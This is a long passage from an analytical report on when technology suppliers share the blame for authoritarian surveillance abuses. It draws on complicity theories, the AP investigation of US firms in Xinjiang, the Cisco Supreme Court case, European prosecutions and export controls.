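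Nokia Siemens sold its monitoring-centre business in 2009, but the business continued as Trovicor and later Datafusion. Amnesty found that Datafusion, by then based in the United Arab Emirates, supplied much of the system that Pakistan uses to tap phones. Selling a division in this way leaves the same supplier in the market under new owners. Nokia also kept selling ordinary network equipment in Iran and signed a new agreement there in 2016. By 2023 it said it was taking on no new business in the country.

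Conduit studied Nokia Siemens alongside the South African phone company MTN and Tiandy, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras. She found that Iran bought from companies across the world, with no clear preference for any country, although sanctions should have made this difficult. Tiandy's sales to Iran reportedly doubled in 2022, the year of mass protests over Mahsa Amini's death in police custody. This suggests that even a heavily sanctioned government can find suppliers. But Conduit chose three companies with long records in Iran, so her study does not cover products Iran failed to buy or how long it waited for others.

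### The market for facial recognition

The interior ministry would probably find another supplier of face-matching software fairly easily. In "Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI" (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman counted 201 export deals for facial recognition by Chinese companies and 128 by American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy the technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest, but no more likely to buy it from the United States. The timing suggests that governments can get the technology when they most want it, although the study does not show how well the products work or whether another supplier had refused to sell.

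The competition continues. In October 2026, Dergacheva warned in *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance* that the main danger of AI in authoritarian countries is that it can be used to suppress any protest.

For a fairly standard product, p might be 0.95 and d only 0.1. A refusal would then avert 14.5% of the harm. If the software would have led to 200 arrests of peaceful protesters, the refusal would spare 29 people on average. Dismissing those 29 because 171 others would still be arrested would be an example of Glover's size illusion. If the ministry wants software built around its own cameras and records, d could be much higher.

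### Good effects are replaceable too

A company that excuses the harm from a sale by arguing that a rival would have made the same sale must apply that argument to the benefits too. The rival would also have created similar jobs, trained similar staff and found as many missing children. A perfectly replaceable company therefore makes no difference to the harm or the benefits.

MTN's network brought Iranians lower prices, easier access to SIM cards and, later, the country's first 4G service. But the Turkish operator Turkcell had originally won the licence, and sued MTN after losing it. If MTN excuses its part in the 2009 network shutdowns by arguing that Turkcell would have obeyed the same orders, it can't take much credit for lowering prices.

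A company can defend selling to an authoritarian government by claiming that it would behave better than a rival. It might promise to limit how the police use its software, for instance, when a competitor would not. This argument works only if a rival would probably make the sale otherwise and the company would behave differently. British politicians have made a version of it about Saudi Arabia's air war in Yemen, saying that arms sales gave Britain influence that it used to protect civilians.

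Christensen doubts that this justified the sales. If another country had supplied the weapons, it would have gained similar influence and might have used it as well or better. Because the seller is arming a force that is killing civilians, he argues, it must show that it is not running an undue risk of making things worse, which is harder when it is unclear who the other supplier would be. The seller must also do enough good to outweigh any extra harm from its lower prices or from signaling to brutal governments that they can expect business as usual. He saw little sign that Britain had done that much good, since the Saudis continued to fight a vicious war.

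A software company that claims to be a better supplier to a ministry than its rivals should name the likely competitor and explain what it would do differently itself. Terms that the ministry can ignore would not make the company a better supplier.

### Refusing when it would change nothing

Christensen argues that a company's offer may do some harm of its own even if the company knows that an identical system will arrive on the same day whatever it does. People whom a regime persecutes can reasonably take an offer to arm it as a sign that the seller cares little about them. If ten companies make offers, each one insults them, even though only one company makes the sale. This harm is real but small compared with imprisonment, and he accepts that it does not settle the matter. It also depends on the victims finding out about the offer, but Christensen replies that there are strong independent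 reasons against secrecy, such as preventing corruption.

People who judge actions by more than their consequences have a more direct reason to refuse. In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job researching them. If George turns it down, a more enthusiastic scientist will take it. If only consequences matter, George should accept. Williams thought George could rightly refuse, because each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do. He argued that requiring George to set aside his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans make that useful would be an attack on his integrity.

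Williams did not think integrity always outweighs the consequences. In his other famous case, a soldier is about to shoot twenty villagers, but offers to spare nineteen if a traveller called Jim kills one. Williams thought Jim should probably do it. But Jim would save nineteen people, while a company with an identical rival saves nobody by selling. Christensen considers a closer comparison, from the philosopher Victor Tadros. The soldier means to kill only one villager, and offers Jim some jelly beans to do it for him. The villager will die either way, yet it seems plainly wrong for Jim to accept.

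A company could object that Jim intends to kill, whereas it only foresees that the police may misuse its software and would be just as happy if they never used it. Christensen accepts this difference, but sketches another objection to selling that does not rely on intention. The seller treats the victims' danger, and other sellers' willingness to supply their abusers, as an opportunity to make money. A funeral director also profits from misfortune, but does so by easing it, while someone who sells police the means to catch peaceful protesters profits by contributing to it.

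Williams's argument about integrity applies more naturally to engineers and owners, who have convictions, than to a corporation. The objection to profiting from the victims' danger applies to both people and corporations. Glover discussed the refusal to take part in evil as the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the Russian novelist, and a critic might call it self-indulgent to avoid doing wrong oneself while others suffer. That criticism has some force against George, since his replacement will work harder on the weapons. It doesn't apply to a company whose rival would deliver exactly the same system on the same day, because the company would lose only its profit by refusing, and the victims would be no worse off.

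## When does a supplier share the blame for abuse?

A company may share the blame for what the police do with its software, even if a rival would have supplied the same system. Similarly, a getaway driver shares the blame for a bank robbery even if the gang had another driver ready. Sharing responsibility for someone else's wrong by contributing to it is usually called complicity.

The UN principles distinguish between contributing to harm and only being linked to it, but include no precise test. Philosophers have tried to explain what makes a contributor blameworthy, and some have tried to measure the degree of blame. Lawford-Smith compares the two best-known theories of complicity in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?* The first theory bases complicity on taking part in a joint project, and the second on knowingly helping someone else to do wrong.

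### Taking part in a joint project

In February 1945 British and American bombers caused a firestorm in the German city of Dresden. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made a significant difference to the destruction. In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) nevertheless holds every crew member accountable for the whole firestorm, because each took part in it intentionally.

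Under what the American philosopher Kutz calls the Complicity Principle, people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in the wrong, and for what the group does, whatever difference their own part made. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) quotes the principle in full. It conflicts with the common belief that people answer only for harm they made a difference to. The replaceability argument relies on that same belief.

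Participants in a joint project share what Kutz calls a participatory intention, meaning each intends to do a part of something the group is doing together. If one friend buys wine and another buys cheese for a picnic, neither purchase makes full sense without the picnic. In *Problematic Accountability*, another chapter of the book, Kutz finds the same structure in many kinds of relationships, "from conspiracy to contract to employment".

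People often deny any such intention by describing their job narrowly. Pauer-Studer recounts two of Kutz's examples. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe they go into land mines as well as household products. Kutz considers him complicit because he keeps working with the company, even if he doubts its aims. Miriam, a researcher with pacifist leanings, works in a university laboratory on technology that the US Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project.

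Pauer-Studer thinks this answer relies too heavily on psychology, because some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no strain between what they do and how they describe it. She would ask instead whether the description is coherent, given the rules and aims of the organisation the person serves. Her main example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the SS. A company could fail a similar test if it called its product a neutral tool while telling the police how well the product controls dissidents.

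Kutz's theory fits people who work closely together, such as a supplier's engineers who spend months in a police control room. It fits an ordinary seller less well. Lawford-Smith points out that people rarely buy a cheap T-shirt in order to take part in exploiting the worker who made it. A distributor who sells hard drives to a police force may also have no aim beyond the sale.

She also objects that the theory spreads blame too widely. Suppose Manu contributes to his workmates' rugby game by politely asking some picnickers to move. But if he kicks their plates and spits in their salad, Kutz's principle seems to make his workmates accountable for that too, since he did it for their shared purpose. If a police force has many suppliers, the principle could make the firm that sold the cameras accountable for a sales trick by the firm that sold the databases.

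### Weighing a supplier's part

Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and Robert Goodin, a philosopher in Australia, developed the other theory from problems in humanitarian work. In a poor country at war, a young soldier asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when he raped someone. She said yes, and later wondered whether her answer had made her complicit.

Lepora and Goodin's summary of their book (2017) defines complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong that has, or could have, a causal effect. People who literally cooperate in the wrong are co-principals, not just accomplices, and each bears full responsibility. Someone who only pardons a wrong after it is over may contribute nothing to it, and so may not be complicit.

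According to Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, the blame for a complicit act depends on four factors:

1. **Badness.** How bad is the wrong that the other person commits?
2. **Responsibility.** Did the contributor act voluntarily, and know that the act could contribute to something wrong? It is enough that the contributor could and should have known.
3. **Contribution.** How much did the act help, or how much could it have helped?
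4. **Shared purpose.** How far does the contributor want what the wrongdoer wants?

Lawford-Smith lists six parts of the contribution factor: how central the contribution is, how close it is to the wrong, whether the contributor can undo it, whether it is part of a repeated pattern, whether the contributor helped make the plan, and how far the contributor and wrongdoer respond to each other.

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives the formula for combining the four factors:

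blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Under the formula, a supplier with zero responsibility is not to blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint, for example, contributes to the robbery but is not to blame for it. A supplier can still be to blame without sharing the abuser's purpose, because the first half of the formula does not depend on shared purpose.

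Suppose the police use a company's system for serious abuse. On invented scales from 0 to 1, the abuse has a badness of 0.8 and the company's contribution is 0.5. If the company had little reason to suspect the abuse, its responsibility might be 0.3 and its blame 0.12. Then a detailed report of the abuse reaches the board, and responsibility rises to 0.9. If the company carries on, its blame triples to 0.36, although the software is the same. If it also partly shares the police's purpose, with a score of 0.2, its total blame rises to 0.54.

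Nobody can measure these things so exactly, and even *On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, an admiring review of the book, calls the framework "a bit clunky". The second half of the formula also oddly adds the same amount for sharing the purpose of a trivial wrong as for sharing the purpose of a terrible one, unless the score for shared purpose already reflects how serious the wrong is. Still, multiplying the other factors makes sense, because a company cannot be much to blame for a terrible crime that it had no way of foreseeing or that it barely helped.

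According to Kutz, a supplier is just as accountable if someone else would have stepped in. Lepora and Goodin think a replaceable supplier is less central to the wrong, which lowers one part of the contribution factor. But its contribution may still be close to the harm, repeated and hard to undo, so it is less to blame but not blameless.

Someone can be complicit without acting wrongly overall. The review gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who contributed to the Nazi war effort but also protected more than 1,700 Jews. Lepora and Goodin set a low threshold for complicity so that people recognise early that they have "a case to answer". A company could accept that it has one and still argue that selling was the best thing it could do.

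### Knowing and intending

Most companies that sell to the police may foresee wrongful arrests but do not intend them. A company that sold face-matching software in order to crush a protest movement would consider the sale a failure if the police never used the software on a protester.

Lepora and Goodin think that knowledge is enough for complicity and that sharing the purpose makes it worse. This seems right, because the help is equally useful to the police whatever the supplier intends. The main worry is that this standard is too easy to meet, since the maker of a popular spreadsheet program knows that some police force somewhere will use it to keep a list of dissidents. But knowing that a few unidentified customers will misuse a product is different from knowing that a particular customer will. The contribution factor also keeps the spreadsheet maker's share of the blame very small.

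Courts have had trouble with the same distinction. *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law* (Hajdin, 2024) describes several cases. In one, a court after the Second World War tried a business owner and his deputy, whose company distributed Zyklon B, a poison for killing lice. They said they had not known that the gas would be used to murder prisoners in concentration camps. The court found that they had known, and sentenced both to death.

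Karl Rasche, a director of Dresdner Bank, had approved large loans to SS enterprises. An American tribunal found it inconceivable that he did not know what the loans were for, but it did not think that lending the money was a crime. It compared him to a merchant who sells building materials knowing that the house will be used unlawfully. The judges added that such a loan might well deserve moral condemnation. Their acquittal therefore does not support the view that a seller who knows of a wrongful use, but does not intend it, is morally innocent.

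A supplier can sometimes tell from an order how the buyer will use the goods. Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, sold Saddam Hussein's Iraq more than 1,100 tons of a chemical used by textile makers and as an ingredient of mustard gas. Iraq had no factories equipped to use it on textiles. A Dutch court concluded that such a large quantity could only be for mustard gas, and convicted him of complicity in war crimes.

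Hajdin finds that international law has mostly settled on knowledge as the test, although the International Criminal Court's statute requires that the helper act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. The German lawyer Thomas Weigend's reading of that phrase narrows the gap between the two tests. He argues that an arms dealer must intend to help a dictator use armed force, but need not want the dictator to use it against civilians. The same reasoning applies to a company that builds a watchlist function for a police force. The company may not care who is on the list, but it intends the police to be able to find those people.

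### From hard drives to watchlists

Suppliers can be much closer to an abuse or much further from it, depending on what they sell and what they know.

| What the company does | Example | What it adds to the company's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Sells general components | Hard drives or chips that reach the police through distributors | Very little, because the contribution is distant and the company may not know who the final user is |
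| Sells standard software to the police | A database program | The company knows the customer, though perhaps not the use |
| Configures a system for a police force | Face matching joined to a city's cameras and watchlists | The contribution is larger and closer, and the engineers learn what the system is for |
| Names the target group in its marketing | A brochure that offers to track a minority | The company can no longer say that it did not foresee this use, and it is trying to profit from it |
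| Maintains the product after the abuse is known | Updates for a system that police have used to jail marchers | Ignorance is no longer a defence, and each update renews the contribution |

Marketing and maintenance can increase a supplier's blame for any product on the list. A hard drive is a general component, and advertising it to the police as a means of controlling dissidents does not make it more useful to them. But the advertisement is evidence that the company knows the police are likely to use the drive this way, and perhaps that it shares their purpose.

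People disagree about where on this scale blame begins. *Against Market Complicity*, an essay on the website of a group of Christian economists, argues that trading with someone does not make a person responsible for decisions he has no power to make. This is reasonable for general components and most standard software, but much less convincing for a system built to order, because the supplier decides what it can do.

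In a 2009 case about companies that had supplied South Africa under apartheid, an American federal court held that selling specialised military vehicles and customised computer systems could amount to complicity, but selling ordinary cars, trucks and computers could not. Hajdin criticises this reasoning because ordinary goods, and money above all, can do as much to help someone commit crimes. He would weigh the harm against the social benefits of the trade. He presumes that selling generic goods is legitimate, but thinks a company must stop once it becomes evident that the goods significantly help the customer commit atrocities.

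The court's line is a good starting point for products, and Hajdin's duty to stop is a good addition. A company that sells thousands of copies of a database program cannot investigate every buyer, but it can act on a credible report that one police force is using the program to decide whom to detain. People who set the threshold as low as Lepora and Goodin do would expect even a seller of general components to be ready to explain its sales, although a short explanation might be enough.

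### American technology in Chinese policing

In September 2025 the Associated Press, an American news agency, published an investigation that can be used to test this scale. Kang (2025) reports in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* that American companies to a large degree designed and built China's police surveillance. The reporters interviewed more than 100 engineers, executives, officials and others, and used leaked emails, classified government blueprints and procurement records. Myle puts the number of emails at 20,000 in *How US Big Tech Wired China’s Digital Police State*. More than 4,000 procurement bids came from ChinaFile, an American online magazine, according to the agency's note on its sources in The Independent. The series won a Pulitzer Prize in May 2026 (Chinascope, *Pulitzer-Winning AP Investigation Raises Questions Over U.S. Tech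 Firms’ Role*, 2026).

The most serious part concerns Xinjiang, where the authorities detained around a million people in camps and prisons. In 2011 IBM bought i2, a program for analysing police intelligence, and licensed Landasoft, a Shanghai company, to sell it to the Chinese police. According to Kang, Landasoft sold i2 to the police in Xinjiang for years and then offered its own product. Leaked emails and records show that Landasoft had copied i2. One of its project managers wrote, "The platform is developed based on i2."

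Landasoft signed contracts with the Xinjiang police in autumn 2015, and the mass detentions began in late 2016. Its software powered the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined police data into files on much of the population and flagged people for questioning. Administrators rated residents as high, medium or low risk, often with a score out of 100. People lost points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55, or being Uyghur. In a single week in 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the police detained most of them.

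The investigation also found examples at every other point on the scale. Chinese policing systems rely on Intel and Nvidia chips. Oracle and Microsoft supplied server and database software that the authorities in Xinjiang used. In 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a Chinese defence contractor, on the second phase of the Golden Shield, the police system whose effect on arrests Xu measured. Contracts to maintain American equipment were still common in 2025, and other firms often did the work.

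Some suppliers explicitly marketed their products for use by the Chinese police. In 2022 the hard-drive maker Seagate said on Chinese social media that its drives were "tailor made" for AI video systems that help police to "control key persons", a term for people on a blacklist. Until August 2025 the American biotechnology company Thermo Fisher said on its website that its DNA kits for the Chinese police were designed for the country's population, including "ethnic minorities like Uyghurs and Tibetans".

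Dell's best-known advertisement is harder to interpret. In 2019 Dell and a Chinese surveillance firm promoted a "military-grade" laptop with "all-race recognition". Unlike Thermo Fisher's website, the phrase names no group. It could mean that the laptop sorts people by race, or only that it recognises faces of every race equally well, which would improve on software that makes more mistakes with minorities. But Dell also hosted an industry summit in Xinjiang's capital that year, when the detentions were well under way, so it had good reason to consider how the police there would understand the phrase.

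### The companies' replies

Several of the companies answered the agency. Oracle and some others did not comment on the record, and HP and Motorola did not respond. The replies address some charges much better than others.

| Charge | Reply | How far it meets the charge |
|---|---|---|
| American companies may have broken export law | IBM, Dell, Intel and others say they follow export controls | Fully, if they are right. A professor of trade law called violations "possible" but said he would need more facts |
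| Agents sold i2 to the police in Xinjiang | IBM has no record of such a sale to the region's Public Security Bureau, and was not aware of dealings between Landasoft and the bureau | Partly. It answers the claim that IBM knew, but not whether it should have checked |
| Landasoft's copy of i2 powered the platform behind the detentions | IBM cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 | Largely, since Landasoft signed its contracts the following year |
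| IBM helped to design the Golden Shield | These were "old, stale interactions". IBM did not contemplate misuse and cannot control it | Weakly, because IBM had presented its technology as a response to unrest |
| Police systems still run on IBM equipment | IBM has barred sales to the police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015 | Partly. It does not cover police elsewhere in China or maintenance by other firms |
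| Dell advertised "all-race recognition" | Dell follows export controls | Not at all |
| Landasoft opened cloud accounts with Amazon and Microsoft in 2018 | Amazon says the use was brief, very limited and not for the software in the crackdown. Microsoft says Landasoft used a self-service portal and that any data has been deleted | Amazon's reply does, if it is accurate. Microsoft's explains how Landasoft got access, not what it did with it |

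A company can obey the law and still know that its customer is persecuting people, so the most common reply, that the sales were legal, answers only the charge of breaking the law. The United States banned exports of military and police equipment to China after the Tiananmen massacre, but sanctions experts told Kang that the ban does not account for newer technology or for general products that police can also use.

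IBM has a fairly good defence on the most serious charge. If Landasoft copied i2 and sold the copy after IBM had cut ties, IBM did not supply the platform that flagged people for detention, and it had no contract to cancel or updates to withhold. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, its contribution was indirect, and it may not have known about it.

IBM's defence of the earlier i2 sales is weaker. The leaked emails and IBM's statement that it has no record of a sale to Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau may both be accurate, since an agent can sell a product without its maker recording the final buyer. But IBM had authorised Landasoft to sell police software to the Chinese police, and Xinjiang had been in the news since riots there killed hundreds of people in 2009. IBM could and should have known about any sale there, even if it chose not to ask, because it could have required Landasoft to name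 every police force it sold to.

IBM's statement that it did not contemplate misuse is the hardest to accept. In August 2009, the month after the riots, it published a pamphlet that cited them and said its technology could help the government to "ensure urban safety and stability". Researchers had already warned that authoritarian states would use such systems for repression, and members of Congress had questioned American technology companies about China, so IBM had at least been told of the danger. A defender could reply that the riots were real and that preventing another massacre is a proper job for the police, and IBM's sales staff may have believed this.

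IBM deserves some credit for banning sales to the police in Xinjiang and Tibet before the mass detentions. The ban also suggests that by 2015 IBM had reason to distrust those forces. The Associated Press's *Takeaways from AP's investigation* reports that Nvidia and Intel ended their partnerships with China's two largest surveillance companies in 2019, the year American sanctions on such firms began. Nvidia says it makes no surveillance systems and does not work with the police in China. Its statement addresses a charge of supplying the police directly, but not the finding that it had helped surveillance companies add AI to their cameras.

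Dell's reply about export controls addresses neither the advertisement nor the later sales. Kang reports that Dell and VMware, its subsidiary until 2021, sold cloud software and storage to police in Tibet and Xinjiang, and to organisations there that supplied data to police, as late as 2022. These were fairly standard products, so they may have contributed only modestly to the abuses. But the abuses were widely known by then, so neither company could claim ignorance.

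### The interior ministry's supplier

The company that sells face-matching software to the interior ministry would start in the middle of the scale, because it would be configuring a system for a police force. It would also have less excuse than IBM had in 2009, because the ministry already jails protesters and the company could not later say it had never considered misuse.

The stated purpose of finding missing children lowers the company's blame but does not remove it. If the company is sincere, it does not share the ministry's purpose in tracking marchers. Its responsibility remains high because it knows the ministry's record. Its contribution would depend on the safeguards, above all on whether the software is restricted to searching for children on an agreed list.

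*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* goes further about a similar case. It treats consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people as co-principals, who share full responsibility for the harm. That judgement is right if tracking innocent people is the agreed aim, but it would be too harsh on a company that agreed only to look for children. If the ministry later asked for a watchlist of protest organisers and the company's engineers built it, though, they would be carrying out part of the plan themselves.

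The company would also share more of the blame if it kept supplying updates after the police had used the software at a march. In Delhi, once the press had reported the software's use at a political rally, renewing the contract on the same terms would have carried more blame than signing it in the first place.

Selling through a local agent would not solve the problem, as Polaroid's experience in South Africa and IBM's in China suggest. The company should know which police forces its agent supplies and expect that the agent may become a competitor.

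If the police use the company's software to arrest protesters, the company owes those protesters something. Lawford-Smith notes that Lepora and Goodin do not say what complicit people owe. She suggests using the political theorist Avia Pasternak's argument that someone who knowingly seeks a benefit from an injustice may owe the victims more than the benefit was worth. By that argument, the company might have to give the protesters more than its profit on the contract.

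## Who should decide: companies, courts or governments?

If police use a company's software to jail protesters, the company may owe the protesters compensation, but they can collect it only if a court will hear their claim. American courts became much less likely to hear such claims on 23 June 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled for the network-equipment maker Cisco in a fifteen-year-old lawsuit over its work for the Chinese authorities. Prosecutors in Europe can still charge suppliers with complicity, and export rules can block some sales in advance. Many sales fall outside all of these laws. Executives often say that elected governments should decide about those sales too, because nobody voted for executives.

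### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The people who sued Cisco practise Falun Gong, a spiritual movement whose organisations the Chinese Communist Party outlawed in 1999. They are victims of the crackdown that followed, or relatives of people who disappeared in it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) sets out their allegations. Cisco denies them, and no court has tested them at trial.

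According to the plaintiffs, the Party wanted a surveillance system, the Golden Shield, that could find Falun Gong members online, but Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it. Cisco campaigned hard for the work. Its chief executive met China's president. The company called Falun Gong members "viruses" and "despicable" in internal files, and its Chinese brochures promoted its products as useful for the *douzheng*, or violent struggle, against them. Cisco won design work in 2001 and later contracts to develop the system. Its engineers in the United States allegedly built software that recognised individual members from their patterns of internet use, and later added video surveillance that could pick them out at protests. Officials used stored information about the plaintiffs' families to threaten the plaintiffs during sessions meant to force them to renounce their faith.

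If all this is true, it would be hard to find a clearer case of a supplier sharing the blame.

The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in American federal courts over wrongs that violate international law. Hardly anyone used it until 1980, when a court allowed a suit over torture abroad. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that the statute itself creates no right to sue, but that judges could recognise new claims in rare cases. A plaintiff had to show that the rule of international law was definite and widely accepted, and that it would be prudent for a court to act without Congress. Later rulings barred suits against foreign corporations and suits over harm with too little connection to the United States. Cisco was one of the few suppliers that victims could still hope to sue, because it was American and its engineers had allegedly done the work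 in California.

A trial judge dismissed the case in 2014, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived it in 2023. The court held that international law clearly recognises liability for aiding and abetting, and that neither foreign relations nor respect for Congress justified turning the plaintiffs away. Judge Morgan Christen disagreed. She pointed out that to win, the plaintiffs would have to prove that the Communist Party and China's Ministry of Public Security had broken international law, and that such a finding could seriously damage relations with China.

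### The Supreme Court's ruling

The Supreme Court ruled for Cisco on broader grounds than it needed to. It held, by six votes to three, that courts may not create any new claims under the Alien Tort Statute. It preserved claims only for the three offences that eighteenth-century lawyers would have had in mind: piracy, attacks on the rights of ambassadors and violations of safe conduct. Since the plaintiffs could not sue over the persecution itself, they could not sue Cisco for helping with it.

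Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave two reasons. First, cases under the statute almost always touch on foreign policy, which the Constitution gives to Congress and the president. Even a suit against an American company requires a judge to examine atrocities by a foreign state. Second, the power to create a right to sue belongs to Congress, which had already created a narrower one in the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991.

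One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under that act, which applies to anyone who "subjects" a person to torture. The court held that it does not cover people who only help the torturer. The vote on this point was eight to one, because Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan accepted the result. Only Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought that a company that equips a torture chamber has subjected the victims to torture.

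In her dissent, she answered the foreign-policy argument. Congress and several presidents had condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, so Beijing was unlikely to hear anything in a private suit that it had not already heard from Washington. China was not a party to the case and had not objected to it, though it had objected to an earlier one. She added that refusing to hear victims can also cause diplomatic trouble, and cited governments, including that of the Philippines, that had asked American courts to let such suits proceed. She would have let judges dismiss diplomatically harmful suits case by case. By 2022, plaintiffs had only ever filed about 300 suits under the statute, and 52 had succeeded.

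Sotomayor is persuasive about the likely effect of this particular suit. However, the American government had filed a brief supporting Cisco, which makes it harder to argue that the suit posed no problem for foreign policy. Barrett's second reason would hold even if the suit did no diplomatic harm, because it concerns which branch of government may create a right to sue.

The judges took no view on whether Cisco had helped with torture, so the ruling does not clear the company of wrongdoing. Cisco did not dispute before the court that international law recognises liability for aiding and abetting. Barrett wrote that the political branches "may well provide redress". Congress could do so by passing a law, but it has not, and the victims' claims have failed as a result.

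The court also left open whether a supplier is liable if it only knows about the abuse or must also share the abuser's purpose. Cisco had asked it to decide this, but the U.S. Supreme Court's order accepting the case, *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe I* (2026), limited the review to whether the two statutes allow claims for aiding and abetting at all. The distinction between knowledge and purpose might not have mattered much to Cisco, because a brochure offering help with the campaign against Falun Gong would be evidence of both. It matters more to a company that knows what the police are doing but is indifferent to it.

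### Prosecutions in Europe

French courts have answered this question in the case of Lafarge, a cement maker that paid Islamic State and other armed groups to keep its factory in northern Syria running during the civil war. In 2021 France's highest court for criminal cases held that a company can be complicit in crimes against humanity if it knows that its help makes those crimes easier to commit, even if it does not share the criminals' aims and only wants to keep trading. In 2024 the court let a charge of complicity in crimes against humanity stand against Lafarge. The company had pleaded guilty in the United States in 2022 to supporting terrorist organisations, and a separate trial in Paris over terrorist financing opened in November 2025.

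French judges have applied the law of complicity to sales of surveillance technology to governments, as well as to Lafarge's dealings with non-government partners. The French company Amesys supplied Muammar Gaddafi's Libya with a system for monitoring internet traffic under a 2007 contract. In 2021 investigating judges charged Amesys and several executives with complicity in torture. They also charged Nexa, a related company that had sold surveillance technology to Egypt. The following year an appeal court cancelled the charges against Nexa but upheld those against Amesys. A charge at this stage means that the judges have found serious evidence, but it is not a finding of guilt.

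In Sweden, two former executives of the oil company Lundin went on trial in September 2023, accused of aiding war crimes in Sudan between 1999 and 2003. Prosecutors say the company asked the Sudanese government to secure its oilfield, knowing that the army would attack civilians to do it. Both men deny the charges, and the hearings lasted more than two years.

Complicity is already a crime in European national codes, so prosecutors there do not need a judge to create a right to sue. They also bring cases in the name of the state, which partly addresses Barrett's concern about private people interfering in foreign policy. But these cases are very slow. Amesys signed its contract fourteen years before judges charged it, and the Lundin trial began two decades after the events. If an executive approves a sale to an interior ministry this year, any verdict could well come after that executive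 has retired.

### BNP Paribas and Sudan

American courts can still hear some claims against companies that help abusive governments if the claims rest on a different law. In October 2025 a jury in New York found the French bank BNP Paribas liable to three Sudanese refugees for helping finance Sudan's dictatorship from 1997 to 2011, despite American sanctions. Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Asks Appeals Court to Toss Sudan Abuse Verdict* (2026) calls the case the first of thousands of refugee claims to go to trial. The jury awarded the three refugees $20.75 million, and in January 2026 the trial judge refused to throw out the verdict, according to Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Loses Bid to Throw Out $21 Million Sudan Verdict* (2026).

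The refugees' claims rest on Swiss law, so the ruling on the Alien Tort Statute does not settle them. Polkes, Matsuoka and Gordon (2026) remark in *BNP Paribas Case Could Upend Global Banking Norms* that few people would expect a Manhattan court to decide a Swiss claim about abuses in Sudan. The case is too unusual to be a good model for other victims, most of whom will not have both a helpful foreign law and a defendant they can sue in an American court.

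The case was still before an appeals court in August 2026, when BNP Paribas last updated its account, *Sudan Litigation* (2025). The bank argues that Swiss and European law authorised the transactions and that the trial judge misread Swiss law. It lists the Swiss and American governments among those that filed briefs in the appeal. The American law firm Berger Montague filed a brief opposing the bank for four African human rights organisations. The firm urged the court to reject what it described as an argument that no financial institution can ever be liable for aiding genocide.

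If the appeals court upholds the verdict, it will challenge the view that lending money is too ordinary an act to count as complicity, which helped to acquit the banker Karl Rasche after the Second World War. The court could instead overturn the verdict by accepting the bank's reading of Swiss law, but that would have little bearing on the duties of banks elsewhere.

### Licences to export surveillance

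Export controls can prevent harm that lawsuits address only afterwards. The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 requires a licence to export surveillance products on a common list, such as equipment for intercepting phone calls and software for breaking into devices. An unlisted surveillance product also needs a licence if a national authority tells the exporter that it may be meant for repression. If the exporter itself reports such a use, the authority decides whether to require a licence.

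The division of labour between company and government is sensible, because the company knows its product and customer, and the government has diplomats, intelligence and the power to refuse. But it works only if the company asks questions and reports the answers honestly. National authorities also differ, so exporters in two member states can receive different decisions about similar customers.

American export controls concerning Xinjiang mainly restrict sales to named customers. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them, over the repression there. They were the region's public security bureau, 19 agencies under it and eight companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial-recognition firm SenseTime.

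A list of names is easy to apply, but this one left out most police forces elsewhere in China. It also came almost three years after the mass detentions in Xinjiang began, so a company that waited for its government would have gone on selling through the worst of them. IBM had already judged the region's police to be a dangerous customer and barred sales to them in 2015. The American rules on AI chips are far more extensive, but they aim mainly to limit China's military power.

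### The European due diligence directive

In 2024 the European Union turned part of the UN standard into law by adopting a directive that requires large companies to carry out human rights due diligence. Amendments adopted in February 2026 narrowed the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and worldwide sales above €1.5 billion, with a separate sales test for foreign companies. The duties begin in July 2029. The amendments also removed a common European rule on when victims can sue, leaving the matter to national law.

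The directive covers a company's supply chain back to the mine or the cotton field, but not how customers use its products. Once a product is made, the directive covers only the partners that distribute, transport or store it for the company, and it leaves out export-controlled goods once a government has authorised their export. A large clothing retailer will have to check whether its suppliers use forced labour. A large maker of police software will have to check how the metal in its servers was mined, but it will not have to check how police use the software.

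This is a serious gap, because the UN principles cover harm linked to a company's products through its customers as well as its suppliers. Export licensing rules also leave out many public cameras, so a sale can fall outside both laws. Legislators may have thought that licensing already dealt with dangerous products.

### The danger of private vetoes

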